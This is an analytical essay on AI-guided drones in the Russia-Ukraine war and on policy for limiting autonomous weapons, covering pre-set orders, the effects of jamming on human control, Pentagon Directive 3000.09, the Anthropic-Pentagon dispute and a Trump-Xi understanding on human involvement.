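Terminal guidance is the other answer to jamming, and it hands control of part of the flight to the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video of one attack. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm the target. By one minute and two seconds, the drone has locked on and the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking." The drone then flies to the chosen point without further input.

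A person still took up to six seconds to confirm that target. Removing that delay would have gained the army very little, but the army could have lost the drone if the signal had dropped afterward.

### How many drones, and how many hits

Makers of guidance software claim high hit rates. Euromaidan Press links to a Forbes article whose headline gives a claimed rate of 80 percent but describes human pilots as still superior. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its module, which costs about $50, can multiply a drone's success rate by up to four. A fourfold increase would raise Jajcay's 20 percent to 80 percent, but a skilled team on a quiet frequency has much less room to improve. Nobody has published a trial in which the same crews flew with and without guidance against the same jamming.

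The enemy's defenses also change. A Euromaidan Press report on Ukraine's drone industry quotes a specialist named Makarchuk as saying that the percentage of drones hitting their targets keeps falling. Both claims could be true if guidance raises the rate for the drones that have it while nets, jammers and shotguns lower it for the rest.

Figures for how many drones carry guidance are incomplete. In July 2025, the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker, had delivered more than 50,000 modules by early 2026. The total, about 83,000, is less than 3 percent of the roughly 3 million FPV drones Ukraine was on track to receive in 2025 (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). Other companies also make modules, so the real share was higher.

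The use of AI guidance has probably grown a lot since. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that guidance spread through short-range FPVs from 2025 and reached larger "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of the larger drones a year, and since the spring of 2026 they have attacked Russian supply convoys as far as about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay, but the National Guard's turn to cables suggests some units still disagree.

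People still choose the targets. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), found no evidence that any country had used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. Such evidence would be hard to get, since an autonomous drone can look like a piloted one. But the human role ends earlier than it used to. A drone that locks on from two kilometers away and flies at 100 kilometers an hour takes 72 seconds to arrive, and if its link to the operator is down, nobody can call off the attack.

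People make fewer decisions than in 2022, but the decisions they no longer make are mostly about steering. In 2023, the analyst Michael Shurkin wrote in *The Future of War, Part 1* that an army might switch to full automation because automated weapons decide faster and because they keep working when communications fail. In Ukraine, armies have automated almost entirely for the second reason.

### Fast strikes and a slow front

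Short kill chains have not produced fast campaigns. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, says Russia took about 1,700 square kilometers in 2026, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Spread evenly along the front, which is roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) long, Drapatyi's figure amounts to an advance of 1.5 kilometers in more than eleven months, or between four and five meters a day. Even Russia's figure amounts to an advance of less than six kilometers over the same period.

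Real advances are concentrated in a few places, but those are slow too. In one of Ukraine's best operations of the year, code-named Vivaldi, its troops pushed a Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometers near Lyman. Meduza says this took several months. If it took only three months, the troops averaged at most 170 meters a day. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces in the Kharkiv region advanced up to 70 kilometers in less than a week.

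In the autumn of 2026, observers disagreed about which side was gaining territory, and their estimates differed by more than the changes they reported. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front, found that Russia took or consolidated about 140 square kilometers in October and lost about 167, Radio Svoboda reported. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an ISW estimate of a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers for November. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) gives another count for the same month, in which Ukraine regained 88 square kilometers.

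Ukraine's General Staff estimated Russian casualties at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, both records at the time. Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that they do not show how many of the soldiers died. But a Western assessment in i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) is close to Ukraine's estimate and projects 500,000 casualties for the year. That projection amounts to almost 300 casualties for each of Drapatyi's 1,700 square kilometers.

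### How being watched slows an army down

The short kill chain is one reason the front hardly moves. Suppose a truck has to drive six kilometers along an open road at 40 kilometers an hour, which takes nine minutes. If the enemy needs 20 minutes to hit what it sees, the truck arrives before the first shell or drone does, but if the enemy needs only three minutes, it has time for three attempts during the trip.

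So the truck stops using that road. Soldiers carry the supplies on foot, at night or in fog, and a delivery that took nine minutes now takes hours. Russian drones have controlled whole highways in eastern Ukraine this way. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* cites a Ukrainian regional official who described crews hanging nets over the roads and struggling to get even medical aid into three towns. Some drones wait beside the road and take off when a vehicle approaches. In early 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater wide battlefield air interdiction campaign*, the Russians near Kostyantynivka were prioritizing such attacks on supply over combat operations.

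Attacking troops have the same problem. Armies used to break through by gathering tanks and infantry at one point and sending them through the gap. If drones are watching the assembly area, the defenders start hitting that force before it moves. A commander can split 100 soldiers into 50 pairs, so the enemy has to find 50 small targets instead of ten armored vehicles. But the pairs reach the enemy line tired, hours apart and without heavy weapons. They can hide in a cellar and perhaps take a village over several weeks, but they can't drive 30 kilometers into the enemy's rear.

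Trenches and mines make this worse, because an attacker who has to stop and clear a path stays in view for longer. Ukraine's main defensive line in the Donetsk region also runs through a chain of fortified cities with plenty of cellars for drone pilots.

In November, ISW judged that Russian forces could not carry out the rapid maneuver needed to cut off those cities (reported in Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). Meduza had already argued in June 2025 that drones made deep advances harder and could prolong the war for years.

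When both armies can strike quickly, each slows the other's movement, and the campaign can be slower than one between two armies that need 20 minutes to carry out a strike. Allen and Husain expected fast strikes to make whole campaigns fast, which may happen when only one side has them.

### Biddle's case for continuity

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks much of this is familiar. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that armies have survived modern firepower since 1918 by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and keeping defenses deep, with reserves behind them. Armies that do this well lose far fewer soldiers to new weapons than test-range results would suggest. How an army uses its forces therefore explains more about who wins than its technology does.

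Biddle applied this to Ukraine in "Back in the Trenches," a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Heavy tank losses, for example, are not new. The British began the Battle of Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 heavy tanks and had only six fit to fight four days later, mostly because of breakdowns and damage, but nobody concluded that the tank was obsolete.

His best evidence is how much results varied while the technology stayed nearly the same. Drones watched the battlefields both near Kharkiv in 2022 and in the south in the summer of 2023. The Ukrainians broke through near Kharkiv, where the Russian line was thin and had few reserves, but failed in the south against deep minefields and prepared trenches.

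A Ukrainian advance after the essay was published also suggests that drones alone had not stopped movement. In August 2024, when FPV drones were already common, Ukrainian troops surprised the defenders of a weakly held stretch of border, crossed into Russia's Kursk region and claimed about 1,000 square kilometers in roughly a week.

The end of the same operation is harder to reconcile with Biddle's argument. Over seven months, Russian cable drones attacked the supply routes until Ukraine's position was unsustainable, and its forces withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio it calls unprecedented, and that many of Ukraine's losses were supply trucks and personnel carriers. Troops at the front can dig in and spread out as Biddle recommends, but vehicles still have to travel the supply routes to reach them.

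A CNAS study also concluded that drones had brought evolutionary rather than revolutionary change to the war. Like Biddle's essay, it covers the war's first two years, before fiber-optic drones and automated guidance became common.

### The case that war is changing in kind

Supporters of the opposite view can point to how heavily the war relies on drones. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said that drones carried out 95 percent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, estimates that the armies use 10,000 drones a day and calls the change a revolution in tactics.

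Drones can now also attack convoys 150 miles behind the front, which used to take expensive aircraft and pilots willing to fly past air defenses. Biddle's advice to spread out is harder to follow at that distance, because an army would have to scatter its depots, repair shops and fuel stores across an area the size of a small country.

Robots have started to replace soldiers on the ground. Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Will Procure 25,000 UGVs*. Fedorov, who was still minister then, wanted robots to carry all frontline supplies. Ground robots completed about 21,500 missions between January and March. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* later gave a total of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions for 2026. Unless the ministry changed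 how it counts missions, the robots averaged at least 20,000 a month after March, about three times the earlier rate.

A few robots have also been used to attack. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners with flying drones and ground robots, without sending infantry. Such an assault spares soldiers from crossing open ground, but people still make the decisions. Pilots steered these machines from a shelter, and robots that carry ammunition to trenches usually have remote drivers too.

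The fighting over Ukraine's cities comes closer to machine speed. Russia has begun to use jet-powered attack drones, which give interceptors much less time. A drone flying at 500 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters each second. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reported that Ukraine shot down 55 percent of these drones in late September 2026. By December 6 the figure was 80 percent, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

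Cheap interceptor drones, which chase and ram the attackers, are an important part of this defense. Ukraine was receiving nearly 950 of them a day in December 2025, according to the Odessa Journal. The published interception rates combine every kind of weapon used against the drones, so they don't measure how much the interceptors contributed, let alone how much faster software did. Drapatyi still called the 20 percent that get through "bloody awful." If Russia sent twice as many jet drones and 20 percent still got through, 40 would reach their targets for every 45 that did in September. Russia reportedly plans to spend $12 billion on making more of them.

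The evidence that warfare has changed in kind is strongest in supply and air defense, but it is much weaker as evidence for hyperwar. An army of remotely driven robots that fights for years over a few villages would be new, but it would need more human decisions than an army of riflemen, because each robot trip needs a driver and each drone needs a pilot.

### Has the faster side been winning?

A fair test of this prediction would need one army to stay faster than the other for a long time. Ukraine may have been faster early on. Russian guns outnumbered Ukrainian ones by 20 to one on some parts of the front, according to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, but the GIS Arta software let Ukrainian batteries fire and move on within minutes. That speed probably helped Ukraine survive, but it did not win the war, and the best Russian batteries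 became about as quick.

Both sides also copy each other. CNAS found that Ukraine repeatedly found new uses for commercial technology, and that Russian forces quickly adapted and imitated them. Russia led with cable-controlled drones, and Ukraine followed. Having them first and in larger numbers helped Russia win in Kursk, although a cable doesn't make a drone any faster. The advantage there depended on how soon each army could redesign its weapons and get them to the front, which takes months.

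Better supporting evidence arrived in the autumn of 2026. Ukrainian forces gained ground in September and October, and ISW concluded that the Russians had lost the initiative in much of the theater. The newsletter *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) put the chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength at 80 to 95 percent. Smart and Pfarrer calculate that Russia was recruiting about 29,000 soldiers a month, so it would need more than two months to replace November's casualties. Some of the wounded will return, but Russia can't sustain such losses for long without a new mobilization.

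Ukraine may now be winning partly because its quicker kill chain lets it kill and wound Russian soldiers faster than Russia can replace them, which would support the hyperwar thesis. But StrategyPage estimates that Ukraine uses 30 percent more drones than Russia, which would cause more casualties even if Ukraine reacted no faster. Russia was also the side attacking across open ground for most of the year. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. If Ukraine does win this way, it will have won by attrition after nearly five years, whereas the thesis implies a short war.

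### Why Taiwan could be different

Neither army began this war with advanced military AI. GIS Arta matches fire requests to artillery, and a $50 guidance module follows a shape on a screen, but neither plans a campaign. The general-purpose models of 2026 arrived after the front was already entrenched. The war is therefore a good test of cheap software used in very large numbers, but a poor test of the machine commanders that James Lacey expects. It is also a land war in which neither side controls the air over the front.

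A war over Taiwan would begin at sea and in the air, and ships can't shelter in trenches or tree lines. The strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so an invasion fleet sailing at 15 knots would be exposed for almost five hours. Cutting the time needed for each strike from 20 minutes to two would let a missile crew make about 150 strikes during the crossing instead of 15, if it had enough missiles. The fleet would also have to stop missiles that arrived within seconds of one another. In the first hours, both sides would therefore have much stronger reasons to hand decisions to machines than a battalion in the Donbas has.

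The naval side of the Russia-Ukraine war suggests that fast strikes do not necessarily make the whole war fast. Ukraine has almost no navy, but its missile and sea drone strikes, which took minutes, sank several Russian warships, including the flagship *Moskva* in April 2022. Russia then moved most of its Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol and kept its ships away from Ukraine's coast, and the resulting standoff has lasted for years.

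## Setting limits before the fighting starts

If a war over Taiwan left people no time to make decisions in its first hours, commanders could still make many of them beforehand. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, recommends this for most of the fighting. David Petraeus is a retired US Army general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The article forecasts formations of drones, ground vehicles and boats, some as large as a battalion, that coordinate without waiting for a person. Instead of approving each strike, commanders would specify in advance what the formation should achieve, what it may attack, where and for how long, and when it has to stop.

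Officers already do something similar with people. A captain who orders a patrol to hold a bridge until noon, firing only on armored vehicles, doesn't approve each shot either. But if a crowd of refugees starts across the bridge beside the first tank, a sergeant will know the captain didn't have this in mind. Software may not recognize this, so Petraeus and Flanagan want its orders to be much more explicit.

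### Twelve drones over a road

Suppose a brigade expects an enemy column to drive along a country road at dawn and sends twelve drones, each with one bomb, to stop it. The rules below about armored vehicles in a corridor and about hospitals and schools come from an example by Petraeus and Flanagan. The other rules are invented.

| Part of the order | Setting |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the column from reaching a river crossing |
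| Targets | Moving armored vehicles |
| Area | A corridor 10 kilometers long and 4 wide |
| Time | 90 minutes from launch to landing |
| Number of strikes | Six, then none until an officer has reviewed the results |
| Ask a person first | Any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school |
| Abort | A recall signal, or a drone that no longer knows its position |
| Lost radio link | Carry on, but attack nothing that needs a person's confirmation |

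Within these limits, the software chooses which vehicle to hit first, which drone to use and when to strike. It might destroy the first and last vehicles to trap the others, which is a sound tactic. But if it does this in a village, the surviving crews may fight from among the houses. The commander would probably have had a view on whether to take that risk, but the order doesn't mention villages.

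The number of decisions the 500-meter rule leaves to people depends on the terrain. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometers, so one hospital and three schools would take up about 8 percent of the corridor. In a city with a school or hospital every kilometer in each direction, the circles would cover about 79 percent of the ground. The same order would let the drones attack without human approval almost anywhere in the countryside but require approval for most targets in a city. That seems sensible, but it would save little time for an army fighting in cities.

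The rule also depends on an accurate map. If the targeting records for Minab still showed the school as part of a naval base, nothing in them would have triggered the software to request human review.

A time limit reduces flying time. If the road is 20 minutes away, a 90-minute mission allows 50 minutes over the corridor. Shortening the mission by a third, to 60 minutes, would leave only 20 minutes there, a cut of 60 percent.

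### When the link fails

In the 35th minute, the enemy jams the radio. Until then, an officer watching the drones was on the loop and could recall them. Now people are out of the loop, although the drones themselves have not changed. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, crews in Ukraine routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

If the order told the drones to fly home whenever they lost contact, a cheap jammer would defeat all twelve. If it let them attack anything, schools would lose their protection whenever the enemy switched on the jammer. The compromise in the table avoids both problems, but a column that parks beside a school and jams the link is safe from the drones. Some armies will do this even though using civilians as a shield is a war crime.

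The time limit matters most here. Suppose the two governments agree to a ceasefire that begins in the 50th minute. Nobody can contact the drones, so they will keep hunting for targets until the 70th minute, when they have to start flying back. With a six-hour limit, they could keep attacking for almost five hours after the ceasefire began.

The limit of six strikes works in a similar way. If all twelve drones share a flaw that makes them mistake farm machinery for armor, they can make six mistakes before someone has to look. If the link is down, they have to stop after six. But if the column is real, six bombs may go unused while the rest of it drives on to the river.

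### Surprises that the order can't cover

Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to specify what a machine should do in unanticipated conditions. A commander can write "if in doubt, hold fire," but the software then has to detect when a situation is doubtful. Suppose friendly troops have captured two enemy vehicles and are driving them back along the road. A program that correctly recognizes the vehicle type may classify them as permitted targets with 99 percent confidence.

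The staff can write a rule for captured vehicles once somebody thinks of that case, and others for crews who wave a white flag or civilians clinging to the outside of a vehicle. But each new rule can conflict with the existing ones. An order with 40 rules has 780 pairs that might conflict, and one with 400 rules has 79,800. A commander's intent of tens of thousands of pages, like James Lacey's, would cover far more situations than the table above, but no staff could check how all its parts interact without relying on software for that too.

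Drones can't see some unexpected changes from the air. The bridge at the river may have collapsed, so the column no longer threatens anyone, or its commander may have just agreed to surrender. Either way, the drones see exactly the vehicles they expected, in the right place at the right time. Smarter software wouldn't help, because jamming keeps the news from reaching the drones.

### Human control or a concession?

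Petraeus and Flanagan accept much of the hyperwar thesis, writing that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." But they want people to keep deciding when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves the war's political aims. Like many of the Chinese military writers, they accept delegation at the tactical level but oppose extending it to the highest decisions.

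Petraeus and Flanagan offer thin evidence that requiring human approval loses battles. They describe an attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 by Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade, reportedly the first offensive carried out entirely with unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, with drones overhead, and infantry later took the ground. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their moves by hand. The brigade lost no machines to jamming. This was only one carefully planned attack, but it succeeded under human control. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge that machines able to fight on their own from launch exist only in "fledgling form."

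However, their case for setting limits in advance doesn't depend on the claim about speed, because a drone that has lost its link needs instructions given beforehand even if its commander has plenty of time to decide.

The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine and still keep command by assigning it a "framework of authority." The commander remains responsible for everything the unit does, including a bad strike, but may have had no influence on the decision to strike.

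An army could measure that influence in exercises. After each one, it would show the commander every strike, with only the information available at the time, and ask whether the commander would have approved it. If the commander would have approved 98 strikes out of 100, the order conveyed the commander's wishes well, but if the commander would have rejected 20, the software was making decisions that the commander had only formally authorized. The exercise should include events that the order's writers didn't know about, since they will have covered the ones they did.

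By this standard, the same order could amount to real control on an empty stretch of road but might be little more than a formality in a crowded town. Rivalry could also loosen the limits. If an enemy requires its drones to get permission within 200 meters of a school instead of 500, the area where they need it is only 16 percent as large. A commander who is losing will be tempted to match that limit, so the two armies would face the same dilemma over how loose to make their limits as they did over whether to delegate.

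### Should a person judge each attack?

Approval at the last moment may give a person less control than it appears to. *Synthesized Command Control*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that by then algorithms could have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person with few real choices. It proposes building human preferences, such as the commander's intent, into the software from the start, so that the software doesn't have to pause for human input at every step.

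This is a good argument, and advance limits also let lawyers and staff spend a week debating a rule before the fighting starts. But the two methods can work together, and a force that uses software to rank its targets probably needs both.

The case for judging each attack rests mainly on proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage the attacker expects, and that advantage changes during a battle. At six in the morning, stopping the column might save a brigade that is still crossing the river. At seven, when the brigade is across, destroying the same vehicle achieves much less but puts the family in the roadside house in just as much danger. An order written the previous evening fixes how much risk to that family is acceptable, unless information that the brigade has crossed can reach the drones.

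INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* accepts that human involvement causes some delay and argues that the delay allows "more accurate discernment." It also maintains that only human reasoning can assess proportionality. That claim is too strong for the models of 2026, which can list the likely harms and benefits of a strike and compare them, though perhaps not reliably in combat. Archiving the system's outputs, decisions and operator inputs, as the article proposes, would help test this, because investigators could compare the software's predictions with what happened.

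The International Committee of the Red Cross has held a position between the two since 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks. It also wants a person to supervise the permitted weapons and be able to step in, which would no longer be possible for the drones over the road once the jamming began.

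### Slowing the fight itself

Instead of writing better orders for a fast fight, governments can try to make the fight slower.

Keeping forces apart is the simplest way to give people more time to decide. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 100 kilometers in five minutes, so two fleets that far apart have about five minutes to check a warning. But a navy that stays 100 kilometers from a disputed island can't easily stop anyone from landing on it. Faster weapons also leave less time, since a missile at five times the speed of sound would cross the same gap in one minute. The demilitarized zone between the two Koreas is about four kilometers wide, which a drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour crosses in a little over a minute and a half.

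Pauses stop one automatic response from triggering the next. Suppose two opposing programs each respond to the other by sending a fifth more drones than the other just sent. If both had to wait for a person to look after five rounds, ten drones would have grown to only about 25 by then. If only one army pauses, its enemy can fire without being fired on. An army can accept that risk when its forces are out of reach or can survive the attack, but hardly when missiles are seconds away.

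A hotline is inexpensive, but it works only if the other side answers. China suspended defense contacts with the United States in August 2022, and the Pentagon complained that China had since refused, canceled or ignored a series of senior-level talks. When the two countries restored some contacts, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) welcomed the step but expected it to remove only a small part of the risk. It also described how a government can cut off contacts and later offer to resume them as a concession.

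Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue. It also reported that their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst, told ABC that the emphasis on such mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

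A phone call is too slow once two swarms are shooting. If it takes five minutes to reach someone with the authority to stop an attack, the call helps only if distance or a pause allows that much time.

Governments can also set different rules for different levels of war. A ship's missile defenses might fire automatically and drones might attack under an order like the one above, while a person approves any move that widens the campaign. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the most serious decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

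The weakness of these rules is that a tactical shot can have strategic results. In RAND's wargame, the conflict changed character once people had died, which suggests treating crewed and uncrewed targets differently. A navy could let its weapons fire automatically at uncrewed craft but require human approval to fire at crewed ones. Its sensors would have to tell the two apart, and an enemy could exploit the rule by putting one sailor on every boat.

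### Washington's rules and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy already relies on advance limits. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input.

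The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some supervised defenses that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is department policy, not law, so a secretary can rewrite it, and Pete Hegseth's new waiver board could probably set its requirements aside.

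In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The drones over the road show why agreement is hard. They need a person's approval for some targets but not others, and a jammer can change how much control a person has mid-flight.

Suppliers can also set limits in advance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. DefenseScoop reported that by March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future.

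Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, under which a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful and pass review. The Pentagon's objection was reasonable, because an unelected company that can forbid a use has some control over military policy. Anthropic also had a reasonable answer: the maker of a product may know its faults best and doesn't have to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. A supplier's limit applies only to its own product, though, and the Pentagon was already using Grok as well.

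Petraeus and Flanagan complained in March that no major American command had the job of working out how autonomous formations should fight. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command could write and test standard limits for autonomous formations, but it could also become an advocate for using more of them.

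### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises. One covers "any military decisions," and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

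A promise that covers any decision might require an officer to approve each drone strike, while one that covers launching major operations would allow a general to start a campaign with one order and leave every strike in it to software. The second version would permit everything Petraeus and Flanagan propose and most of what Lacey proposes, since Lacey also wants people to decide whether to start a war.

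The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control," but does not mention military decisions. By contrast, the White House put the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in a written statement, and China's summary echoed it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the new agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

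Even a signed agreement would need to define an autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Under that definition, the twelve drones would not be autonomous when they took off, because an officer could recall them. After the jamming began, their status would depend on whether a time limit set the night before counts as human oversight.
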